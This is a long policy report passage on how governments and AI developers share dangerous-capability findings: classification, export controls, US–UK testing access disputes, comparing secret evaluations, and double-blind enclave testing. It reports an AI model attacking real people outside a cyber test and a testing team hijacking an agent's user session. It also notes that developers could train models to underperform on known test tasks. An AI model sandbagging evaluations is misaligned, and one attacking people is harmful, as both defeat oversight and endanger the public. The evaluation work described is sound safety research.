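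A safeguard engineer could start work with this summary. It leaves out the threshold, the products attacked and any intelligence about real attackers, but also the number of attempts, which would probably have been safe to include. If the testers succeeded twice in 20 attempts, the true rate could be from about 1% to 32%, whereas if they succeeded 200 times in 2,000, it is probably between 9% and 11%. An engineer should help design the summary's format before the test, because a classification officer may not realise that the number of attempts matters.

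Separate summaries of the same secret can also confuse readers. The NSA and two other agencies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat in the cryptographic discoveries. The same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in its own notice. Both statements can be true, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but The Rupture Brief notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile them. One official should compare all the summaries with the full report before any agency releases one.

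### Protection against speed

One argument for classification is that the best tests may use real secrets. A nuclear expert has to know how a weapon works to grade a model's answer, and a cyber test is more realistic if it includes flaws that no developer has seen. Keeping the test secret also stops developers from training their models on it. Officials with clearances can compare the result with intelligence about what attackers are trying to do, and they face criminal penalties for leaking it, which a company's confidentiality agreement cannot impose.

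Critics reply that secrecy delays fixes and hides mistakes. After reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, Budd argued that open results help other researchers and had warned businesses about security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models. The Federation of American Scientists worries that nobody outside the responsible agencies can catch an error in the classified test. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money, carry out the assessments. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would add time and expense, but it would bring in independent experts without publishing the test.

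The case for secrecy is strongest for nuclear weapons data, which stays dangerous for decades. The NNSA's work with Anthropic also suggests that a developer can build a useful safeguard without seeing that data. Secrecy is harder to justify for a jailbreak, because the developer's engineers are usually the only people who can fix the model. If an agency keeps the technique from them, any attacker who discovers it independently can still use it.

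In an emergency, Executive Order 13526 lets an agency head disclose classified information to people without clearances to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the country. This exception does not override the Atomic Energy Act's rules on Restricted Data, and officials may hesitate to use it. A developer should therefore ask each agency in advance who can authorise such a disclosure and how to reach that person at night. Before handing over the model, while it still has leverage, the developer should also ask for a deadline for the releasable summary.

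## Passing findings to allied governments

American developers can be barred from sharing a finding with a tester in London even when their own engineers may read it. Governments have rules for sharing secrets with other countries, and export law applies even to companies that have never handled a classified document. But when British testers did not get to test an important American model in September 2026, the most likely cause was an informal request from the White House.

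### Which rules bind whom

Before two governments exchange classified information, they normally sign a security agreement. Each promises to protect the other's material about as well as its owner does, to use it only for the agreed purpose, and to get the owner's consent before giving it to a third country. The United States and Britain signed theirs in 1961. Their codebreaking agencies, the NSA and GCHQ, have a closer arrangement that dates from 1946. Britain's NCSC is part of GCHQ, but UK AISI belongs to a civilian ministry, so a finding that moves easily from the NSA to the NCSC may reach UK AISI late or not at all.

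The promise to ask before passing material on is a form of originator control, the rule that whoever supplied information decides where it goes next. Governments share more under this rule because they keep a say over their secrets. But a recipient may learn of a danger and be unable to warn the people it threatens. If the NSA told the NCSC about a secret flaw in a Danish company's router, the NCSC would need American consent before telling the Danes.

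Originator control is weaker inside the US government. Under Executive Order 13526, an agency may pass classified information to another American agency unless the originator has marked it to forbid this. Courts can also override originator control. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal ordered the publication of seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence about the treatment of a detainee, Binyam Mohamed. The foreign secretary had warned that the United States might share less intelligence if the paragraphs were published. The judges ruled as they did partly because an American court had already made similar findings public. Parliament later restricted such disclosures.

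American officials can also mark a document NOFORN, which bars its release to any foreign government or foreign national, including close allies. Another marking, REL TO, lists the countries that may see it. Officials can also put NOFORN on some sensitive unclassified information. If they put it on a test summary, a developer's British engineers could not read it, though their American colleagues could. A developer should therefore ask, before the test begins, for a version that allies can read, because officials find it easier to write a report for foreign readers than to clear a finished one for release to them.

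These rules apply to a test that a developer pays for and runs itself only if a contract or clearance brings them in, but export controls apply without either. The main American export controls, the Export Administration Regulations, restrict information needed to develop, produce or use items on a government list, which includes dangerous pathogens, certain hacking tools and code-breaking equipment. Sending such information abroad is an export. Sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States, even in conversation, is also an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". If an engineer in San Francisco explains a controlled method to a British colleague in the same office, this legally counts as an export to Britain. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

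Whether the engineer needs a licence depends on the method and the country. Many exports that require a licence for China don't require one for Britain, and an exception covers many exports to the governments of close allies. Stricter rules apply to military technology and nuclear assistance. American law can also apply after the material leaves the United States. If UK AISI shows it to an Indian employee in London, that can count as a re-export to India.

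Two exclusions help with dangerous capability findings. The entries on hacking tools exclude vulnerability disclosure, so a developer can generally tell a foreign software maker about a flaw in its product to get it fixed. The main rules also exclude published information. A company can therefore publish a finding without a licence even when it would need one to send the same finding to one ally in confidence. The bird flu researchers faced the same problem in 2012.

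In the worked example, the developer could send UK AISI the volunteers' success rates at once, since nobody could use them to make anything and they are therefore not controlled information. A transcript with new and workable steps for producing a listed pathogen might be controlled, so the developer could ask its export lawyers about it first.

| Rule | Developer | Testing institute | Security or intelligence agency |
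|---|---|---|---|
| Security agreement between states | Only through a clearance or a classified contract | Covers classified material from the other government | Covers all such material |
| Originator control | Only through a clearance or contract, though a developer can write its own version into a testing agreement | Needs the supplier's consent before telling a third country | The same |
| NOFORN marking | Staff with access may not show the material to foreign colleagues | CAISI may not send it to UK AISI | The NSA may not send it to GCHQ until the originator agrees |
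| Export controls | Apply to its own unclassified findings | A foreign institute may need permission to pass material on | US agencies can often use an exception |

### What allies have tested together

The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together. Later that year they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, then published reports covering biology, cyber attacks and software development.

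The work of CAISI and UK AISI in 2025 shows what a developer can gain from two governments. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* summarises the companies' disclosures. CAISI found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that carries out tasks on a computer. Its testers combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, which in some conditions let them control a user's session remotely and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards. Both institutes attacked several versions of the filters that protect Anthropic's models, and Anthropic changed the filters' design in response.

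The companies gave the testers extensive access. UK AISI had versions of OpenAI's models that do not refuse requests, and it could read the reasoning of the program that monitors them. It is less clear how much the two institutes told each other. When testing OpenAI's models, they worked on different problems, and each reported its findings to the company. This is good evidence that a developer can work with two allied governments at once, but weaker evidence that the governments share findings freely with each other.

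A larger group exchanges less sensitive material. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, brings together the institutes of ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union. In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, for academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. A second exercise compared how well two models' safeguards held up in ten languages. A third covered AI agents that leak private data, assist with fraud or carry out hacking tasks.

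In these exercises the institutes exchanged test questions, translations, methods and scores. The published accounts do not mention any exchange of unreleased models or secret biological tests. Ten governments would struggle to agree on a common level of secrecy, and some have little experience of protecting such material. But staff who have worked together on harmless tests will know whom to call if they find something dangerous.

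### The dispute over Claude Mythos 5.1

The US government was already giving American users priority before September. When it lifted the export controls on 30 June 2026, Anthropic had restored Claude Mythos 5 only to a group of US organisations that the government had approved four days earlier. Anthropic was still discussing foreign partners with officials. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in early July that the administration was keeping the most powerful models from allies. UK AISI nevertheless had Mythos 5 by July. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how, during one of the institute's cyber tests that month, the model tried to attack real people unconnected to the test.

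Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, to approved partners on 1 September. About a week later, the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the company had not let UK AISI test it before release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper said that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received access. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. Its launch announcement had said that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to add foreign partners.

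British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American developers. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a related fear that only Washington would get to review the most capable models. The government was milder in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that UK AISI continued to work with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "only last week", before its public release. At that point, the reported withholding of Mythos 5.1 could have been one company's decision rather than part of a wider shift.

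On 24 September, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. They cited one person familiar with the matter and one senior administration official, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story published by Deccan Chronicle. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) notes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, also acknowledged that the institute lacked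 access to Anthropic's model.

The request probably explains Anthropic's decision, since Politico wrote that the company appeared to have complied. But neither Anthropic nor the White House has confirmed the connection, and the report came out more than three weeks after the launch. GPT-6 Astra fits the official's description of the policy only if American testers had finished with it before UK AISI began, and the reports do not establish that they had.

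Politico reported a request to wait, and its sources described no legal order, but some later accounts went further. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) opened by stating that UK AISI would get no access to the companies' new models. It also linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the companies had already launched those three models on 22 September, so nobody could still test them before release. Other writers called the request a ban or an order. After the export controls of June, a developer had reason to comply even without a legal order.

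The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision, and that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the reversal. A Reuters story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), adds that the White House and both companies did not immediately comment. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) reports that the Telegraph's account also covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind, a company Politico had not named in September.

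Narayan confirmed the new arrangement on 12 October. He told Bloomberg he was "very confident" Britain would be able to test the latest models, but said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. Neither government appears to have published any terms.

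The best evidence that access has resumed is that UK AISI had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for four days before its release in November. It is less certain whether access to Anthropic's models has resumed. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for the model, but applications made after launch are not evidence of testing before it. UK AISI could clarify whether the October arrangement works by saying when it received Mythos 5.2 and whether American officials had to approve this first.

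### What European Union bodies have seen

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September through voluntary access, after months of talks. By then Anthropic had released the model's successor, which ENISA did not have, according to Bloomberg.

The European Commission's AI Office has a stronger legal position. Anthropic has signed the EU's code of practice, which required it to send the AI Office a full model report if it placed Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, on the European market in September. The AI Office may have received detailed findings about a model that UK AISI could not test without safeguards. British testers could still have used Fable as ordinary customers, but its safeguards would have hidden much of what they wanted to measure.

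The AI Act also lets the Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it. Britain has no equivalent power, so it depends on the developers' consent and, since September, the US government's. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued during the dispute that an institute in this position "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. But a British law might not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had offered it only to American organisations and a country has little power over a model that nobody sells there.

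### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In the case of the cryptographic weaknesses, officials passed on a finding rather than access to a model. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the US government, which then briefed the UK's NCSC. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that the NCSC considered the discovery new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. Like the American agencies, the NCSC saw no immediate threat.

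American agencies issued their public warning on 2 December, and the companies published their joint statement on 5 December. Because the companies have withheld the discovery dates, outsiders cannot tell how long American officials knew before they told the British, or how much of a head start American networks had.

The sequence gave operators of the most sensitive American networks instructions they could act on. Britain could vouch for the warning, which made it harder to dismiss as marketing by two AI companies. The public learned that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US encryption standards, so organisations know what to move to. The methods had apparently not leaked by 5 December. The NCSC's confirmation would carry more weight if the agency disclosed whether its mathematicians checked the method or relied on an American briefing.

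Other details did leak. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, which protects much online finance. Sources told Reuters that the NSA had asked companies to pause related research. Filippo Valsorda's inference about elliptic curves required only the NSA's published advice.

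Each of these details was harmless or even reassuring by itself, but together they narrow the search. The official statements rule out the newer standards, the leak about RSA-2048 rules out another large group, and the NSA's advice suggests where to look among the rest. An attacker still has to discover the method, but knowing that it exists and roughly where it lies helps a mathematician considerably, and perhaps helps a team with thousands of AI agents even more. Governments that plan a joint warning should decide together which algorithms they are willing to rule out, since each one that any of them rules out also gives attackers a hint.

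### Home government first, or allies at the same time

Supporters of telling the home government first can point to the cryptography case. The American government can order its agencies to act and prosecute officials who leak. Telling only one government also makes it easier to trace leaks and avoid conflicting warnings. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change adds a strategic reason, arguing that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

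The July test of Mythos 5 gives this side another argument, since a foreign institute lost control of a powerful American model. But the case also supports the other side, because it led to findings that American developers can use and might not have obtained without UK AISI. British researchers recreated the incident in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often attacked people even in scenarios where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would do real harm. They found similar behaviour in other companies' models.

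Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the exclusion of UK AISI a "worrying precedent" and said the institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, American officials who insist on testing first are giving priority to the team with less capacity. A second team can also catch mistakes, and British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so an attack that starts in Britain may spread to the United States.

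A longer-term risk is that allies who cannot predict their access to American models may turn to Chinese ones instead, as five senators warned in an August letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). They asked the administration how it would avoid disrupting access for allied users, and whether it would again use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) compares the situation to satellite navigation, where Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, because the United States might deny others its GPS signal. The university's Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski want Britain to negotiate guarantees of access between governments, because a commercial contract does not bind the US government.

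The harm from a delay depends on the finding. Before a company releases a model, attackers cannot use it, so an ally that learns of its abilities two weeks late mainly loses time to prepare. A delay is more harmful when the finding is a jailbreak for a public model, because attackers can use it the day they discover it. A weakness in existing encryption is somewhere in between. Two companies found the December weaknesses independently, so a hostile government might find them too, and allies should get an early warning even if they never receive the method.

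The two sides may be closer on pre-release testing than September's argument suggests. Executive Order 14409 allows American officials up to 30 days with a model before a limited release, and UK AISI needed only four days for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the US review took 20 days, a British test could follow it with six days left. The White House's request reportedly had no end date, so British testers could not plan around it. Under a fixed limit, the developer could let an ally test the model once the time ran out, unless American officials objected in writing. That would let American officials test American systems first without excluding everyone else.

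A developer can prepare for this by covering the ally in its agreement with CAISI from the start. The agreement should name the foreign institute, list the material it may receive and set a deadline for sending that material. The developer can also send its general conclusion to the ally and the US government on the same day, and keep the model, the transcripts and the attack methods for later. This would give the ally time to bring in the right specialists while disclosing little that could do harm.

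### What could go to a rival state

Very little of a dangerous capability finding could safely go to China. A jailbreak, a list of weak points or a transcript about a pathogen could help an attacker there, and American export law would restrict sharing much of this material. Even a report to a Chinese software maker about a flaw in its own product would not stay with the company, because Chinese rules require it to tell the government within two days.

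Warnings about accidents are more promising. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if an unexplained incident created a risk of nuclear war, although neither trusted the other with its weapons designs. Governments could make a similar promise about an AI agent that escapes its developer's control and spreads across foreign networks. The warning would need to describe how the agent behaves, which systems it has reached and how to block it, but not how the developer built it. China could also receive anything that is safe to publish, such as general advice on containing agents during tests. A direct call would still help, because the Chinese officials who need the advice might otherwise not notice it in time.

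## Comparing results that cannot be shown

When developers or governments exchange scores but keep their tests secret, recipients have trouble placing results from different testers on one scale. One model may score higher than another because it is more dangerous or because its tester wrote easier questions. Scientists normally settle this by running the same test and publishing their methods.

Publishing a dangerous capability test can help attackers and lets developers train new models on the questions, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of leaked test questions. Xu and colleagues found strong signs that questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that leaked questions inflate the scores of larger models more.

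A leak of the test tasks can also lower a score, because a developer may prefer its model to do badly on a dangerous capability test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer that knows the tasks could train its model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on those tasks.

### Two secret tests and one anchor model

Suppose developer A's new model solves 62% of A's 200 secret test items, and developer B's new model solves 71% of B's 150. B's model looks more dangerous because its score is 9 percentage points higher.

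Each score is uncertain because a different selection of items would have given a slightly different result. The standard error of a success rate p on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin is about 1.96 times that. The margin is 6.7 points for A and 7.3 for B. The margin on the gap between them is √(6.7² + 7.3²), or 9.9 points, so the 9-point gap is just within the margin of error even if the tests are equally hard.

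To find out whether their results are comparable, developers A and B both run the same anchor model on their own tests, because they cannot share the questions. Exam boards do something similar, called equating, to keep this year's pass mark in line with last year's, often by reusing a few questions.

| | A's test | B's test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own model | 62% | 71% |
| Anchor model | 40% | 52% |
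| Lead over the anchor, in points | 22 | 19 |
| Lead over the anchor, in log-odds | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The anchor did better on B's test, which suggests that B's test is easier. Ranking the two new models by their lead over the anchor reverses their order.

Percentage points are a poor unit for this comparison because the same gain in ability adds fewer points near 0% and 100%. Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, avoid this problem. The odds for A's model are 62 to 38, or 1.63, and the anchor's odds on the same test are 0.67, a ratio of 2.45. For B's model the ratio is 2.26. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.90 and 0.82. Logarithms help because, in the simplest statistical model of testing, the log-odds of success equal the AI model's ability minus the test's difficulty, so subtracting the anchor's log-odds on the same test cancels the difficulty.

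A's model is still ahead, by 0.08, but the 95% margin on that difference is about 0.62 if the four scores are independent. Confirming a lead this small would take about 60 times as many items, roughly 12,000 for A and 9,000 for B. An official who received these figures should treat the order of the two models as unknown and suspect that B's original lead came mainly from an easier test.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

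- Both tests measure the same ability.
- The items within each test are about equally hard and do not depend on each other.
- Both developers ran the same version of the anchor, with the same tools and the same limits on time and computing.
- Each developer tried as hard with the anchor as with its own model.
- None of the models had seen the items.

More anchors can test the first assumption. Suppose a second, weaker anchor scores 15% on A's test and 22% on B's. In log-odds, B's test then appears easier by 0.47, close to the 0.49 that the first anchor gave, which supports the link. A third anchor that scored 50% on A's test and 45% on B's would undermine it. The most likely explanation would be that the two tests measure different skills, for example breaking into networks on A's and finding flaws in code on B's, and that no single scale covers both.

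An anchor also has to stay the same. Companies update and retire the models they offer online, so a model that testers can download and keep is better. Testers can also run it on their own computers, whereas using a rival's online service would send the rival every secret test item. But open models are less capable than the best closed ones, and an anchor that solved only 2% of each test would leave the tests' relative difficulty uncertain by a factor of more than four in the odds.

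UK AISI has compared two of its private tests, an existing cyber range and a new one, by running the same seven models on both. It did 122 runs in all, or about nine per model on each range if it divided them evenly.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's public models. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* lists Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI. The tests examined how models behave, such as whether they resist jailbreaks or deceive people, but testers examining whether models can help build a weapon would face the same difficulties.

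Running the same test on both companies' models ensures that the models face the same questions, but OpenAI (2025) acknowledges in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* that other inequalities remained. Its researchers knew OpenAI's models far better than Claude, which they reached only through the public interface that customers use. Both companies switched off some external safeguards that would have interrupted the tests. OpenAI left out tests involving developer messages, which are instructions from a business building on the model, because the two companies structure these messages differently.

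One of OpenAI's tests checked whether a user could talk a model out of its standing instructions. People had found the attacks by working on particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed those conversations to Claude. Because the attacks suited the weaknesses of OpenAI's models, OpenAI had expected the two Claude models to do better than o3, and they did. A fairer test would have used equal numbers of attacks developed against each company's models.

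Scoring also made the models hard to compare. In one jailbreak scenario, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes. On questions designed to provoke made-up answers, Claude refused up to 70%, while o3 and o4-mini refused fewer and got more wrong. A single score would have hidden that difference. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 100% on a test of keeping a password secret, so the test could not rank them.

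OpenAI asked readers not to draw sweeping conclusions, and Anthropic's researchers called the science of such tests "new and far from mature". Still, the companies showed that rivals can run each other's models with little preparation. OpenAI found the work fairly straightforward. It thought that standard testing software would make the work easier, and that CAISI and UK AISI were well suited to provide it.

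### Facts to send with a score

Many disagreements between testers come from conditions that a sender can describe in a few lines without revealing a single test item.

| Fact | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Attempts per item | A model that solves an item 30% of the time on one try solves it 97% of the time within ten |
| Time and computing allowed | A model that runs out of its budget counts as having failed |
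| Safeguards on or off | In the earlier example of 180 volunteers, 45% succeeded with safeguards off and 22% with them on |
| Starting access | A model that begins inside a network has skipped the break-in |
| Grading | An automatic grader may reject correct answers or accept wrong ones |
| Interrupted runs | Counting one crash as a failure turns 11 out of 11 into 11 out of 12 |

Irregular's report on GPT-6 Astra shows why it matters how successes are counted. The model's average success rate on the CyScenarioBench suite was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On another suite, it solved 20 of 22 challenges "at least once". Someone who compared the two results directly might conclude that the second suite was far easier, but part of the gap may come from counting a challenge as solved after a single success.

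Most of these facts belong in the Frontier Model Forum's public tier. The main drawback of disclosure for senders is embarrassment, since a short list of tools and a small budget show how little effort went into a reassuring result. The recipient still has to judge how much each difference matters, because a list of conditions explains a gap between two scores but does not remove it.

### One private test for every model

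A trusted third party can keep the test, run every developer's model on it and publish only the results. Nobody then needs to work out how scores on different tests compare. UK AISI's cyber ranges are the clearest working example.

The first widely reported cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps made the comparison more useful, because if only complete solutions had counted, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that never got past the first step.

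OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos also became the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts per model, the 30-point gap on The Last Ones has a 95% margin of error of about 42 points, so that range alone is not enough to conclude that the newer Mythos was better than GPT-5.5.

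A private test also doesn't guarantee equal conditions. UK AISI gave Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 an average of ten runs each, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Three older models had 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens, with only five continuing to 100 million. UK AISI published these numbers, so readers can see where the comparison rests on less data.

By December the newest models were succeeding every time, which made them hard to compare. The security firm SpecterOps had helped to build the Zero Energy range, and the NCSC had reviewed its design, but both Astra models solved it in every completed run. An unrelated fault had reduced GPT-6 Astra's total from 12 runs to 11. A perfect record is compatible with a true success rate as low as 74% over 12 runs and 72% over 11, so these results do not show which model is better.

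Readers can compare time and cost even when they cannot see the results themselves. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many readers saw that run in headlines, but comparing it with another model's median would exaggerate the difference.

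GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range, but it might have with more time, more tokens or different prompts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). UK AISI cannot measure how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. An anchor model would help only if it solved each range in some attempts but not all, and on Zero Energy one model always failed while the other two always succeeded.

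The setup error in Zero Energy has little effect on the comparison, as long as all three models had the same advantage. UK AISI plans to run the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, and report the results separately.

UK AISI also measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, which reveals nothing about the test items. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the longest tasks that a model completes with a given reliability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, UK AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. Its earlier estimate was 8 months. Other testers could report results in the same way, but they would have to agree on who counts as an expert, because an item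 that takes one specialist an hour may take another a day.

The results also help governments plan. UK AISI found in 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months in cyber tests, and that the gap had since narrowed. An agency can use that estimate to guess when an ability now restricted to one company will be available to anyone.

The main weakness of third-party custody is that the custodian can compare only the models it receives. Ticong reported, for example, that Anthropic had kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before release. Thesis9 notes that no other developer's model has a result on Zero Energy yet, so the December figures cannot rank OpenAI against Anthropic. UK AISI intends to test other labs' models on Zero Energy.

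A custodian also has to persuade developers that it can protect their models. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on 39 experts, some from frontier labs, to work out how outsiders could safely access frontier AI.

### Public stand-ins and sealed results

A tester can publish a harmless substitute for a secret test and check how well it predicts the secret results. In biology, the substitute might test the same laboratory skills on a harmless microbe. The tester runs perhaps ten models on both tests and works out which secret score usually goes with each public score. Anyone can then run the public test and estimate a model's dangerous ability.

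Public scores become less reliable predictors of secret scores over time because developers can train on the public questions. Suppose models that score 80% on the public test have usually scored about 75% on the secret one, and a new model scores 80% on the public test but only 55% on the secret one. It has probably learned the public questions without gaining the wider skill. The tester therefore has to keep checking new models on the secret test, and should replace public questions once predictions start to fail. The public questions may also miss the few steps that make the real task dangerous, because their writers must leave those steps out.

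If A reveals its score first, B can rerun its own test until it gets a more convenient result. Sealed commitments prevent this by fixing both scores before either is revealed. Each side writes down its score with a long random string and puts the text through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint and is practically impossible to reverse. They exchange fingerprints, then reveal the texts, and each checks that the other's text produces the fingerprint it received. Without the random string, B could compute the fingerprint of each of A's 201 possible scores and find the match.

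A developer can seal its test items and analysis plan in the same way. Years later, when the items are harmless, an auditor can confirm which ones the developer used.

Sealing a result takes almost no effort, but it proves only that nobody has changed the text, not that the score is true. A developer could also seal several results and open the one it likes. Trask and colleagues cite a finding by Singh and colleagues that one frontier lab tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best. On a 200-item test like A's, the best of 27 equally capable versions could score about 7 points above its true level by luck alone, and a developer hoping to look safe could likewise pick the lowest. Developers should therefore register each test with a hub such as the FMF before running it, so that a missing result is visible.

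### Running a test that neither side can see

Even a sealed test has to be run on the model, so the tester normally sends the questions to the developer's computers, or the developer hands over the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that many proposals for private testing protect the developer's secrets but neglect the tester's.

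Cryptographers have several ways to protect both. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted, and secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes enclaves as the most promising of these but leaves open whether they can handle models with billions of parameters.

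A double-blind test in an enclave works roughly as follows:

1. One party rents a computer with an enclave and starts the agreed software on it.
2. The chip signs a fingerprint of that software with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. Both parties check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the software they agreed to run.
4. The developer sends the model and the tester sends the questions, each through an encrypted connection.
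5. Both approve the code. Either may hide parts of it, provided the hidden parts use only a list of functions that cannot send data out.
6. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops the PySyft software for such tests, tried this with UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024. Both sides used public material in place of secrets, running the old model GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the participants needed 28 minutes on a joint call to agree on the test and run it. Moving the material and computing the result took only 71 seconds of that. Each side could see part of what the other supplied. Anthropic could read the testing code but not the dataset, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025),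 and the evaluators could see the model's architecture.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trials in which both sides had real secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of a commercial Gemini Flash Lite model. In one trial, AVERI, an evaluation non-profit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. In the other trial, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

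The trials partly resolve the doubt about model size, and earlier measurements suggest that the encryption slows the computation by less than 5%. But Trask and colleagues, who include staff from the participating organisations, acknowledge two gaps in the protection. Google could not easily rewrite its model to use only open code, so AVERI had to accept some parts it could not inspect. Google's own services also signed and checked the proof of what the enclave was running.

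The second gap matters more because Google, the cloud provider, had also made the model. An enclave protects a tester as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer do not conspire. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, but a government with questions about pathogens should insist on using a cloud company that has no stake in the score and on checking the proof through a separate service.

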